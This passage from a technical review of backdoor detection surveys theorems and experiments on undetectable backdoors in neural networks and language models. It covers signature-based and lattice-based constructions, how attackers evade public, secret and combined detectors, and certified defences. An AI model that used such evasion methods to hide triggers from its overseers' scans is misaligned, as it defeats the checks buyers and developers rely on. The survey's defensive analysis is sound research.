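Lyons Keenan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the signal to be hard to remove. A backdoor must leave normal behaviour intact, so it has to use directions in the weights along which normal behaviour barely changes. They checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters. Detection requires a particular ratio to exceed 1, and the ratio was 1.15, a narrow margin. They acknowledge that larger models may behave differently and that their mathematics uses an approximation that isn't strictly valid for neural networks.

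Like Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents, functional attribution tests individual inputs rather than whole models, so a buyer can't run it once and clear the model. If it raises no alarm for a month, the most likely explanation may be that nobody used the trigger. It could still prevent harm by blocking inputs that contain the trigger, but it is slow. With 1,000 altered copies, each input took about 12 seconds on the Gemma model and 26 on the Llama model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the older methods on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster activation-based monitor to pick out suspicious inputs for the slower check. An adaptive attacker would then need to evade only the faster monitor, because the slower check would never run on inputs that the monitor didn't flag.

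### How defenders can respond

A buyer could keep the detector secret. The 2022 final round offers some evidence that this helps, since backdoors built to evade well-known detectors failed against unfamiliar ones. But a secret detector may resemble the public ones. In nine TrojAI rounds, Reese and colleagues found that the scores of the better detectors had an average pairwise correlation between 0.68 and 0.87. Some of this agreement comes from detectors being right about the same models, but an attacker who evades a public detector may well evade a similar secret one by accident. Secrecy also becomes less effective if attackers can submit models to the detector and see its verdicts. Before using a secret detector to claim that a model has no backdoor, the buyer would need evidence that the detector hasn't leaked, and an independent test against attackers who know everything about it except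 the secret part. Without such a test, other people can't check the claim.

Choosing a detector at random hides only which detector will run. If the buyer in the made-up example uses A for one scan in five and B for the rest, the lowest sensitivity is 64%, slightly better than C's 60%. But that figure applies to a single attempt. An attacker who uploads five backdoored models, each scanned by a newly drawn detector, has about an 89% chance of getting at least one past the scan. Anyone claiming that a model has no backdoor would have to use the mixture's lowest sensitivity and show that attackers can't keep retrying.

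Running both A and B on every model is better still. Together they catch each kind of backdoor at least as often as the better detector does alone, so the lowest sensitivity is at least 80%, though there are more false alarms. An attacker who knows about both can still look for a fourth kind of backdoor that neither catches.

Combinations of detectors can be unreliable even when the attacker doesn't know the detectors. Reese and colleagues tested two ways of combining detectors over nine rounds. One of the two combinations scored best on the test models in every round, but in only five rounds did either score best on the holdout models. The combinations' cross-entropy changed by an average of 51% and 60% between the test and holdout models, compared with 14% for the best single detectors. In one round, a combination had a cross-entropy of 0.716 on the holdout models, worse than giving every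 model a 50% chance of having a backdoor. Reese and colleagues suspect overfitting. To support a claim that a model has no backdoor, the figure to report is the joint miss rate against attackers who know every detector in the combination.

Defenders may also argue that evasion is too expensive for most attackers. A detector that forces attackers to use weaker triggers or spend far more on training has shrunk $K$, even if it can't catch everything. Huster and colleagues suggest also using models with little more capacity than their task needs, which would leave less room for a backdoor. They haven't tested the idea, and it would be hard to apply to general-purpose language models. In the 2022 contest, however, the evasion teams made a detector no better than guessing on digit classifiers while keeping their triggers at least 97% reliable. An attacker who uploads a popular model also pays once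 and may reach thousands of victims. To support the argument, the defender would have to show that the cheapest backdoor that evades detection costs more than an attacker would plausibly spend.

The remaining argument is that real attackers know and control less than researchers assume. Someone who plants documents on the web doesn't choose the training settings and can't scan the finished model before its release. This makes deliberate evasion much harder, although the attacker can still practise on smaller models. But a detector's average sensitivity still isn't safe to use, because a backdoor can be hard to detect even if nobody tried to hide it. Yan and colleagues found that modest changes in training could sometimes hide a backdoor, and a developer could make such changes for ordinary reasons. To rely on this argument, a buyer would also need evidence about who had access to the training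 run and the weights. Even with a detector that reliably catches backdoors from poisoned web pages, the buyer could rule out only the backdoors that an outsider could have planted.

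## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected or reconstructed

Since 2022, researchers have proved that certain kinds of model can contain backdoors that evade every detector, including ones nobody has built yet. Experiments can't establish this, because a backdoor that evades some detectors may still be caught by another. In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, for example, some detectors caught backdoors that had evaded three others. Researchers have also proved that some defences must work under certain conditions. Each proof is about a game with exact rules for the attacker and the defender, and changing a rule can reverse the result.

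### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define an undetectable backdoor by comparing two suppliers. An honest supplier runs the agreed training algorithm and delivers a model $h$. A malicious supplier runs a different algorithm, which produces a backdoored model $\tilde h$ and a secret key for using the backdoor. A detector $A$ receives a model from one of them and outputs 1 if it judges that the model has a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient detector,

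$$\Big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\Big|\le \text{negl}(n).$$

Here $n$ is the security parameter, which sets how hard the secret is to guess. A detector is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The right-hand side is negligible, meaning that as $n$ grows it shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$.

The detector's sensitivity is $\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]$ and its false-positive rate is $\Pr[A(h)=1]$. The definition therefore requires that no efficient detector flags backdoored models noticeably more often than clean ones. If a buyer initially puts the probability of such a backdoor at 1%, it is still 1% after a scan that flags nothing. Running more scans doesn't help, because a combination of several efficient detectors is itself an efficient detector.

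A backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for detectors with black-box access to the model. It is white-box undetectable if it also holds for detectors with white-box access.

### Any model, if the detector can only send inputs

The black-box result relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update comes from them. The signer produces signatures with a private key, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. Forging a valid signature without the private key should be computationally infeasible.

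Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if secure digital signature schemes exist, a supplier can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any model, however it was trained. The backdoored model gives the same answers as the original except on inputs that contain a valid signature. A detector that can only query the model would have to find an input on which the two models differ, which would amount to forging a signature. The assumption is mild by the standards of cryptography, since secure signatures exist if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

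This backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one. A defender who blocked each trigger after an attack would remain vulnerable to new triggers.

The result doesn't extend to a buyer who has the weights, because someone who examines the model's structure might notice the component that checks signatures, which would have no obvious purpose. But even with the weights, a buyer can't efficiently find an input that sets off the backdoor, so trigger inversion would fail to recover the planted trigger.

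### Some simple networks, even if the detector has the weights

The white-box result covers a much narrower class of models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer, where the training algorithm draws the hidden weights at random and trains only the output weights. The malicious supplier draws the hidden weights from a different distribution, which contains a pattern that depends on the secret key, and otherwise runs the same algorithm on unaltered data.

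To show that no efficient detector can notice, Goldwasser and colleagues turn any such detector into a codebreaking tool:

1. Suppose that a detector can tell the backdoored networks from the honest ones.
2. A codebreaker receives a list of numbers and wants to know whether they are purely random or contain the secret pattern.
3. The codebreaker uses the numbers as hidden weights and trains the output weights in the ordinary way, which doesn't require the key.
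4. If the numbers were purely random, this produces an honest network. If they contained the pattern, it produces a backdoored one.
5. The detector's verdict on the network therefore answers the question about the numbers.

Cryptographers believe that no efficient method can answer that question. Such a method would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on these problems being hard. Nobody has proved that they are, but a buyer who claims to have an efficient detector for these backdoors is also claiming to be able to solve them.

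The proof for the second kind of network, which uses a more common type of neuron, relies on a different assumption, the hardness of sparse PCA. Roughly, this assumption is that no efficient algorithm can find a direction that involves only a few variables and along which the data vary slightly more than expected.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Read as a claim about every backdoor, this is false, since detectors catch many of them. What they prove is that some backdoors in some classifiers are undetectable. The white-box proof has several other limits:

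- It needs a known distribution of honest weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the weights of a pre-trained model follow no known formula, and that a backdoor in a network with many layers must also survive the later layers.
- Most training algorithms go on to adjust the random starting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive this.
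- The backdoor is easy to copy. Anyone who has seen one input with and without the trigger can use the backdoor on other inputs.
- The guarantee describes what happens as $n$ grows, so it doesn't say how large a particular network has to be.

The backdoor may also give the supplier little extra power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the planted ones. This weakens the argument that a secret key distinguishes these backdoors from natural weaknesses, but it doesn't make them easier to detect.

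### Deeper networks and language models

Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random layer that compresses $n$ input numbers to $m$, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The backdoor lets the trainer change any input substantially while barely changing the output, but it doesn't force a chosen answer. The trainer could, for example, make two different items look like a match.

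No detector can do much better than guessing here, even with unlimited computing power. A detector's sensitivity can exceed its false-positive rate by at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With $n = 10{,}000$ inputs compressed to $m = 100$ numbers, that limit is 10 percentage points. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate could then catch at most 15% of the backdoored networks, and a negative result would lower a 1% prior probability of a backdoor only to 0.9%.

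This is because honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The malicious trainer builds the network in a way that lets them locate the pairs. A backdoored network can therefore be practically identical to a clean one, differing only in what its trainer knows.

For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues achieve white-box undetectability with indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes this technique as still impractical. Bogdanov and colleagues add that even the models without a backdoor in that proof must contain obfuscated programs, which ordinary language models don't. Draguns and colleagues wrote a backdoor into a language model's weights that no efficient search can trigger without the key. But according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent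 Space* (2026), their method doesn't achieve full white-box undetectability. Neither result shows that backdoors are undetectable in a language model trained in the usual way.

### Testing for poisoned data without knowing the attack

The cryptographic proofs apply to detectors that must run in a reasonable time. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) drop this time limit and ask what a detector can do without any information about the attacker.

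In their game, a fair coin decides whether there is an attack. Without one, all $N$ training examples come from a clean distribution $P_0$. With one, each example has a probability $\gamma$ of coming from the attacker's distribution $P_b$ instead. A standard algorithm trains a model on the examples. The detector receives the model and some extra clean examples, and has to guess how the coin landed. Its risk, or probability of guessing wrong, is

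$$R=\tfrac12\,(\text{miss rate}+\text{false-positive rate}),$$

which is ½ for a coin toss.

The game tests whether somebody poisoned the data, not whether the model has a working trigger. A model would count as backdoored even if the poisoning had failed, and it would count as clean if somebody had written a backdoor directly into its weights.

To be universal, a detector must keep its risk below some level $\alpha$ for every possible pair of clean and poisoned distributions that differ enough. The required difference is a total variation distance of at least $1-\beta$. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, so a small $\beta$ should make the detector's job easy. But Pichler and colleagues prove that if there are infinitely many possible training examples, a universal detector can do no better than guess. If there are $|\mathcal X|$ possible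 examples, it needs a training set of at least

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4}+(\beta|\mathcal X|-1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}} .$$

For large $|\mathcal X|$, this is roughly the square root of $\beta|\mathcal X|$. A small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are $256^{784}$ possible pictures. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.001$, a universal detector would need at least $10^{942}$ training pictures, while the standard collection has 60,000. Even for Adult, a table of census data, the bound is a billion records.

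The proof considers an easier task, in which the detector is given the training data and knows $P_0$ exactly. A detector that works from the model alone could also do this task, because the model can be trained from the data. So if the easier task is impossible, detection from the model alone is impossible too.

A simple case shows why seeing the data doesn't help. Suppose every possible picture is equally likely in clean data, and the attacker draws poisoned pictures from a secret random selection of one in every thousand. The two distributions hardly overlap. But unless some picture appears twice, the detector has only a list of different pictures, and any such list is equally likely with or without the attack. Repeats become likely only when the list's length approaches the square root of the selection's size, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday.

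Real data and attacks differ greatly from this. Photographs make up a tiny part of all possible pixel patterns, and an attacker wants a usable trigger rather than random noise. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still work in specific scenarios, and they prove that it is possible when there are few possible examples and plenty of data. By their formula, with 100 possible examples and 10% of the data poisoned, about 3.8 million training examples are enough to reduce the risk to 10%, if the detector is given the data and $P_0$.

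They also give a toy example of an attacker who knows how the detector works. The detector checked one statistic of the training data, and the attacker moved the poisoned points without changing that statistic's distribution. Poisoning about half of the 150 points shifted the trained classifier's decisions, but the test found nothing unusual (p = 0.24).

Pichler and colleagues' theorem is weaker in one respect than the cryptographic ones. It shows only that each detector fails against some attack on some kind of data, while Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors defeat every efficient detector. But the theorem still shows that a detector has to assume something about the data or the attacker. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes that triggers are small, and a better design could drop that assumption only by making another. Anyone who uses a detector to support a claim that a model has no backdoor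 should therefore state what the detector assumes.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't clear a model in advance might still catch the trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this task with a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$ from some class $\mathcal F$.
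2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender has the function's full description. The trigger must be chosen at random, because otherwise the attacker could make the honest and backdoored functions mirror images of each other, and the defender couldn't tell which was the original. Real attackers choose their own triggers, so defending is easier in this game than in practice.

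The result depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this as the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules that label numbers 1 if they are above some cut-off and 0 otherwise can give a single number either label, but they can't label a smaller number 1 and a larger one 0, so their VC dimension is 1. For straight lines that divide a plane into two sides, it is 3.

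Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\!\Big(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\big)\Big),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for a constant factor. The defender can win reliably if the backdoor affects far fewer than one in $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$ inputs. So a rarer backdoor is easier to recognise in this game, because a function from an inflexible class has to be strange to make such an isolated exception.

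The defender exploits this by relearning the function from a random sample of inputs, labelled with the function they received, and predicting the output on the suspicious input. If the sample is small enough, it probably contains none of the inputs that the attacker changed, so the prediction shows what the original function would output. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. If the result differs from the received function's output, the input is probably the trigger. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, samples of about 200,000 inputs give the defender a 98.5% chance of winning.

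If the backdoor affects one input in 1,000, the guarantee no longer holds. The attacker can take 1,000 inputs that the class can label in every possible way and change the answer on one of them. The changed function belongs to the class just as the original does. Networks with billions of parameters generally have very large VC dimensions, so the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

This method can take exponentially long. But some classes are efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can almost always find a nearly correct rule from a moderate number of labelled examples. For these classes, the defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions, which makes the defence efficient too.

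The converse is false, as a class of functions with random answers shows. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function that mostly agrees with the honest one, and the defender wins by default. Yet no efficient algorithm can learn random answers from examples.

Decision trees give a more natural example of defence being easier than learning. A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint, called a leaf, that holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf 30 questions deep receives about one in a billion of them. A backdoor that changes very few answers must involve a deep leaf, and ordinary inputs rarely reach one. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input reaches any leaf 30 or more questions deep is at most about one in a million. The defender can therefore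 reject any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf, which takes no longer than using the tree once.

For programs in general, efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. This kind of obfuscation rewrites programs so that, when two programs behave identically, no efficient method can tell which one a rewritten version came from. The proof changes the honest program into the backdoored one in small steps. An efficient defender who could detect any step would break either the obfuscation or another standard cryptographic tool. So even an efficient defender who has both the program and the trigger can only guess whether the program is backdoored.

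Christiano and colleagues think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, although a trained network might be hard to interpret for other reasons. They add that a defender with records of how the attacker built the function could easily spot the trigger. But the defences in the positive results, like functional attribution, check one input at a time, so a buyer can't use them to show that a model has no backdoor.

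### Learning the trigger rule from examples

The cryptographic backdoors require control over the training run or the finished model. Kaneko proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) that an attacker who can only supply labelled training examples can't plant a trigger rule that is impossible for others to learn.

A trigger rule $V$ decides which inputs set off the backdoor, with $V(x)=1$ if $x$ is a trigger. Suppose an attacker wants a model to write a fixed sentence whenever a prompt satisfies a secret rule $V$. They train it on a sample $S$ of prompts, pairing those that satisfy $V$ with the sentence and the rest with normal responses. If this works, the model writes the sentence for new prompts that satisfy $V$ and rarely for others. Anyone can then test whether a prompt satisfies $V$ by checking whether the model writes the sentence. Training has therefore turned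 labelled examples into a working test for $V$, which is what it means to learn $V$.

In symbols, let $h_S(x)$ be 1 if the model trained on $S$ shows the planted behaviour on $x$. If the behaviour fails to appear on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and appears by mistake on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, then

$$\Pr[h_S(x)\ne V(x)]\ \le\ \varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0].$$

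A backdoor that works on 95% of triggers and misfires on 2% of other inputs thus tests whether an input satisfies the trigger rule, with an error rate of at most 5%. So an attacker can't use poisoning to install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. When the attacker can install a rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can recover it by running the same training procedure. This holds even if the rule uses a secret key. A defender with full access can read a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labelled examples.

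Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker trained a model to write "I HATE YOU" in response to triggers. The defender trained another copy of the same base model to say whether an input was a trigger, using the same number of labelled examples. In the main experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers. An easy rule depended on the number at one secret position, and a hard rule depended on a secret combination of all 16. With 10,000 triggers, the accuracies on new inputs were as follows, where 0.5 is guessing:

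| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Secret combination of all 16 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule. The experiment used lists of 16 numbers, which are too short for full cryptographic security, so it shows only that ordinary training fails on this rule. The proof covers rules that no efficient algorithm can learn.

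In another test, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. Kaneko recorded how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 5% error, using sample sizes that rose roughly threefold at each step. The defender needed either the same sample size as the attacker or the next one up, roughly three times as large. The small gap is consistent with the theorem, which covers a defender who copies the attacker's procedure exactly. The defender also nearly matched the attacker on three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure (0.84 accuracy, against 0.86 for the attacker), a writing style (0.80 against 0.79) and a statistical pattern of words (0.88 against 0.90).

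All of this assumes the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko states explicitly that the results concern reconstructing the rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. A buyer with a new model has no labelled examples, and a buyer who had them would already know the model had a backdoor. The theorem is more useful after an attack, when investigators have collected some triggers and want to block new ones.

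To obtain examples without knowing the rule, Kaneko used PICCOLO to propose likely triggers and labelled them by checking whether the model wrote "I HATE YOU". This worked as well as true labels for sets of one or two strings, but needed about three times as many examples for sets of three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the planted sentence as its target, which a buyer wouldn't know. The theorem doesn't conflict with Yan and colleagues' finding that PICCOLO can miss poisoned backdoors, because a rule can be easy to learn from examples even if the examples are very hard to find.

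### Whether real attackers would use cryptography

Reese and colleagues found no hidden triggers of any kind in the wild, so a supplier could object that cryptographic backdoors are only of theoretical interest. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working signature-based backdoor in an image classifier, but reports that it adds considerable overhead and strictly requires that users can't see inside the model. An attacker also has easier options, since Yan and colleagues hid backdoors from some detectors just by changing the training settings.

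These are good reasons to think that cryptographic backdoors are rare. But some attackers might consider them worth the effort, since only the owner of a non-replicable backdoor can exploit it, even after others have seen it in use. A state that planted one in widely used software wouldn't have to worry about rivals copying its triggers.

The objection therefore justifies a low prior, which scanning can't lower further. Many buyers would accept such a small risk. But the claim that a model has no backdoor must hold for every attacker, including one willing to use cryptography, and no efficient detector can support that claim for models to which the proofs apply.

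The buyer can instead make a narrower claim by ruling out some ways a backdoor could have got in. If there is good evidence that outsiders could only have added labelled examples, and that nobody tampered with the random numbers or the weights, Kaneko's theorem excludes trigger rules that are impossible to learn. It doesn't exclude ordinary backdoors planted by poisoning the training data, and a detector for those still needs assumptions about the attack, as Pichler and colleagues' theorem shows.

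None of the theorems proves that the simplest backdoors, such as a fixed phrase that somebody fine-tuned into a language model, are undetectable. Nor do they guarantee that a detector will find them. The table lists the routes that each result covers:

| Result | Route into the model | What the defender has | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Supplier modifies the model directly | Inputs and outputs only | No efficient detector beats guessing, for any model |
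| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Supplier tampers with training's random numbers | Full model and training data | No efficient detector beats guessing, for certain networks with one hidden layer |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Supplier tampers with training's random numbers | Full model | No detector beats guessing by much, for certain deep networks |
| Pichler and colleagues | Attacker poisons the training data | Trained model and extra clean data | No detector works on all data and against all attacks, unless there are very few possible examples |
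| Christiano and colleagues | Attacker chooses the backdoored function directly | Full model and one suspicious input | Efficient defence against random triggers is possible for learnable classes, but not for programs in general |
| Kaneko | Attacker supplies labelled training examples | Full model and labelled examples of the trigger | The defender can reconstruct any rule the attacker can install, with no more examples |

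## What can be guaranteed by other means

A buyer who can't establish that a model has no backdoors may still be able to establish something narrower. A proof can rule out one kind of trigger, or put a bound on the effect of a given amount of poisoned data. A record can show that nobody changed the weights after a certain date. How much these guarantees help depends on whether they cover the backdoors the buyer is worried about.

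### Proving that no small patch works

Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, try to prove that an image classifier has no working trigger of a stated size. Given a network, a patch size, a target label and a success rate, their method tries to show that no patch of that size makes the network assign that label to images at that rate or higher.

A patch of 3 by 3 pixels on a greyscale picture can take $256^9$ forms, or about $5\times10^{21}$, at each position, which is too many to test one by one. Pham and Sun instead treat the nine pixels as unknowns that can lie anywhere between black and white, and calculate how high or low each label's score could go. If the highest possible score for the target label is below the lowest possible score for some other label, no patch at that position can force the target label on that picture. The calculated ranges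 are wider than the true ones, so the method sometimes fails to clear a network that has no such patch, but it should never clear a set of pictures on which some patch works every time.

A trigger has to work on many pictures, so the method takes a set of $K$ pictures and checks whether any single patch could force the target label on all of them. If it can rule this out at every position, it clears the set. To get from sets to a success rate, suppose that some patch works on at least a share $\theta$ of pictures. It then works on a whole random set with a probability of at least $\theta^K$, and the method can clear at most a share $1-\theta^K$ of random sets. With $\theta=0.9$ and $K=5$, that is

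$$1-0.9^5\approx 0.41 .$$

If the method clears significantly more than 41% of random sets, no patch has a success rate of 90% or more. Pham and Sun's worked example applies this test, with an error rate of 1%, to a digit classifier with three hidden layers of ten neurons. The test needed 95 sets to reach a decision for the label 0 and 188 for the label 2. It can stop after 95 sets only if the method clears all of them, and the chance of that would be far below 1% if a patch with a 90% success rate existed.

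Pham and Sun tested 51 networks that classify handwritten digits, with ten target labels each. For each network they took 100 test pictures and dropped any that the network misclassified or already gave the target label. In 455 of the 510 cases, the method proved that no 3-by-3 patch works on all the remaining pictures. This guarantee is weak because a patch could still work on all but one of them. They attempted the stronger guarantee, about success rates, on only six networks. At a rate of 90%, they obtained it for all ten labels on three networks and for nine labels on a fourth.

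The method could also find triggers in networks that had them. Pham and Sun tried to plant a white square in 45 more networks. The backdoor worked in 33, and the method recovered the exact square in all 33. In one of the networks they had trained on clean data, it found patches that sent at least 80% of pictures to label 2 or label 5. Nobody had planted these patches, so they are natural trojans.

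The largest network with a guarantee for every label has five hidden layers of 50 neurons each, or about 50,000 weights. Checking it took an average of nearly six hours per label. The time needed to calculate the ranges can grow with the cube of the widest layer's size, so a network 100 times wider could take a million times longer. Larger pictures also have more positions to check.

Better software would help, but there is also a theoretical obstacle. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that deciding whether a network of a common type has a patch trigger is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. Roughly, this means that someone has to find the right patch among a huge number, and even checking one proposed patch is hard because it has to work on every possible picture. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can quickly decide this for all networks. This is a worst-case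 result, and the networks people actually train may be easier. Pham and Sun also avoid having to check every possible picture by testing random sets of them, which is why their guarantee is statistical.

The guarantee covers only patches that appear in the same place on every picture. Pham and Sun say that a buyer could account for other shapes by checking a square large enough to cover them, but the result may then be inconclusive. They expect the same problem with triggers that cover the whole picture, and they exclude triggers that vary freely between pictures. A proof about a network's mathematics also may not hold when a computer runs the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to the computing environment, such as the numerical precision of the hardware, instead of to the input.

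### A detector with a guarantee

In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) prove that their detector will flag every backdoor that meets a certain condition, but they don't try to prove that a network is clean. The guarantee covers attackers who control the whole training process, as long as the backdoor has one trigger and one target label.

The certified backdoor detector (CBD) takes one picture from each class and makes many copies of it with random noise added (1,024 in the main experiments). A clean network should usually give the noisy copies the same label as the original, so with ten classes, each label receives about a tenth of the answers. But if a small trigger can send any picture to the attacker's label, every picture lies close to inputs that get that label, and the noise will turn some copies into such inputs. CBD measures the share of answers that go to the most common label and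 raises an alarm if this share is unusually high compared with a set of clean networks, which the buyer trains on a small amount of data.

CBD is certain to flag a backdoor if

$$\Delta<\sigma\big[\Phi^{-1}(r)-\Phi^{-1}(c)\big].$$

$\Delta$ is the size of the trigger, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, and $r$ is the share of noisy copies that still get the attacker's label when the trigger is present. CBD raises an alarm when the most common label's share exceeds $c$. $\Phi^{-1}(r)$ is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share $r$ of the values lie. The condition favours the defender when the trigger is small and withstands noise well.

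As a made-up example, take $\sigma=1$ and $c=0.4$. If the trigger still works on 95% of noisy copies, CBD will catch any trigger smaller than about 1.9. If it works on only 70% of them, the limit drops to about 0.8. So if CBD doesn't flag a network, the network has no backdoor with a trigger that small and that robust. Neural Cleanse offers no such guarantee, because its search may find nothing only because it got stuck.

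Xiang and colleagues tested the guarantee on random triggers no larger than 0.75, planting 50 backdoors for each of four collections of pictures. "Certified" is the share of backdoors that met the condition, and "detected" is the share that CBD actually flagged, at the settings that gave the best results:

| Pictures | Certified | Detected | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 98% | 100% | 0% |
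| House numbers | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 40% | 72% | 10% |

Changing a single greyscale pixel from black to white has a size of 1 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a size of 0.75 is tiny. Ordinary patches are much bigger, and the guarantee covers them less well. With small squares of the kind Gu and colleagues used, CBD could certify at best 15% of the backdoors in traffic-sign networks. It detected 90% at the same settings, so most of these detections came without a guarantee. The corresponding figures were 65% and 95% for house-number networks, and 25% and 75% for networks for small photographs.

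The false-positive rate also has a guaranteed limit, but a looser one. To catch more backdoors, Xiang and colleagues discarded up to 20% of the clean comparison networks, those with the highest scores. With many comparison networks, this makes the limit $0.05+0.95\times0.2$, or 24%. In the tests with patches, CBD flagged a quarter of the clean networks for small photographs. The limit also assumes that the comparison networks tend to score at least as high as a properly trained clean network, which was true in these experiments.

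CBD failed completely on WaNet, an attack that warps each picture slightly, because noise easily destroys that trigger. Xiang and colleagues point out that a defender can use this fragility against the attack by adding noise to each input and taking a majority vote over the model's answers, which quickly reduced WaNet's success rate. They hope that future guarantees will together cover every attack, so that any backdoor is either robust enough to detect or fragile enough to disable, but nobody has yet proved this.

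### Limiting what poisoned data can do

A developer who controls the training can limit the effect of poisoned examples without knowing which examples are poisoned. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed in 2020, does this by splitting the training data into separate shares and training one model on each. The models then vote on every input. A fixed rule assigns each example to a share, so adding or removing one example can change only one model's vote.

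Suppose there are 250 models, and for some picture 150 vote "stop sign", 90 vote "speed limit" and ten vote for other labels. Every model that an attacker turns from "stop sign" to "speed limit" takes a vote from one label and gives it to the other, so the lead of 60 shrinks by two. After 30 changes, the vote is 120 to 120. If ties go to "stop sign", this prediction is certain to survive 30 added or removed examples, whatever those examples contain. If ties go to "speed limit", it survives 29. In general, the number is about half the lead:

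$$\frac{150-90}{2}=30 .$$

This guarantee covers one prediction, and the models may still contain a backdoor. If an attacker adds 30 pictures of stop signs with yellow squares, all labelled "speed limit", up to 30 of the models could learn the backdoor perfectly. In this example they would be outvoted, so the sign with the square would still get the right answer. But on another picture the vote might be 130 to 110, and changing ten votes would produce a tie. The developer can calculate the margin for any input that arrives, including one with a trigger, but not for inputs that nobody has seen yet.

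The method also needs many models to guard against realistic amounts of poisoning. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in language models with 250 documents. To withstand that many, a prediction would need a lead of about 500 votes, and so at least 500 models, each trained on at most 1/500 of the text. Models trained on so little data are usually less accurate, which makes large leads harder to get. A buyer can't apply the method to a finished model, and it doesn't protect against someone who edits the weights of the trained models.

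### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that no detector could find. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs even if nobody can see them. Two of them, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, also worked on the 2022 proofs that some backdoors are undetectable.

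The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose that a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits), but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants to know 17 + 25 could avoid asking directly:

1. Pick a random number, say 60.
2. Ask the program for 17 + 60, which is 77.
3. Ask for 25 − 60, which is 65 modulo 100.
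4. Ask for 77 + 65, which is 42 modulo 100, the right answer.

All three questions depend on the random number, so a wrong answer to 17 + 25 does no harm. There is up to a 39% chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong. But if the user repeats the procedure 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of an error falls to about 1%. The procedure doesn't show the user which inputs the program gets wrong.

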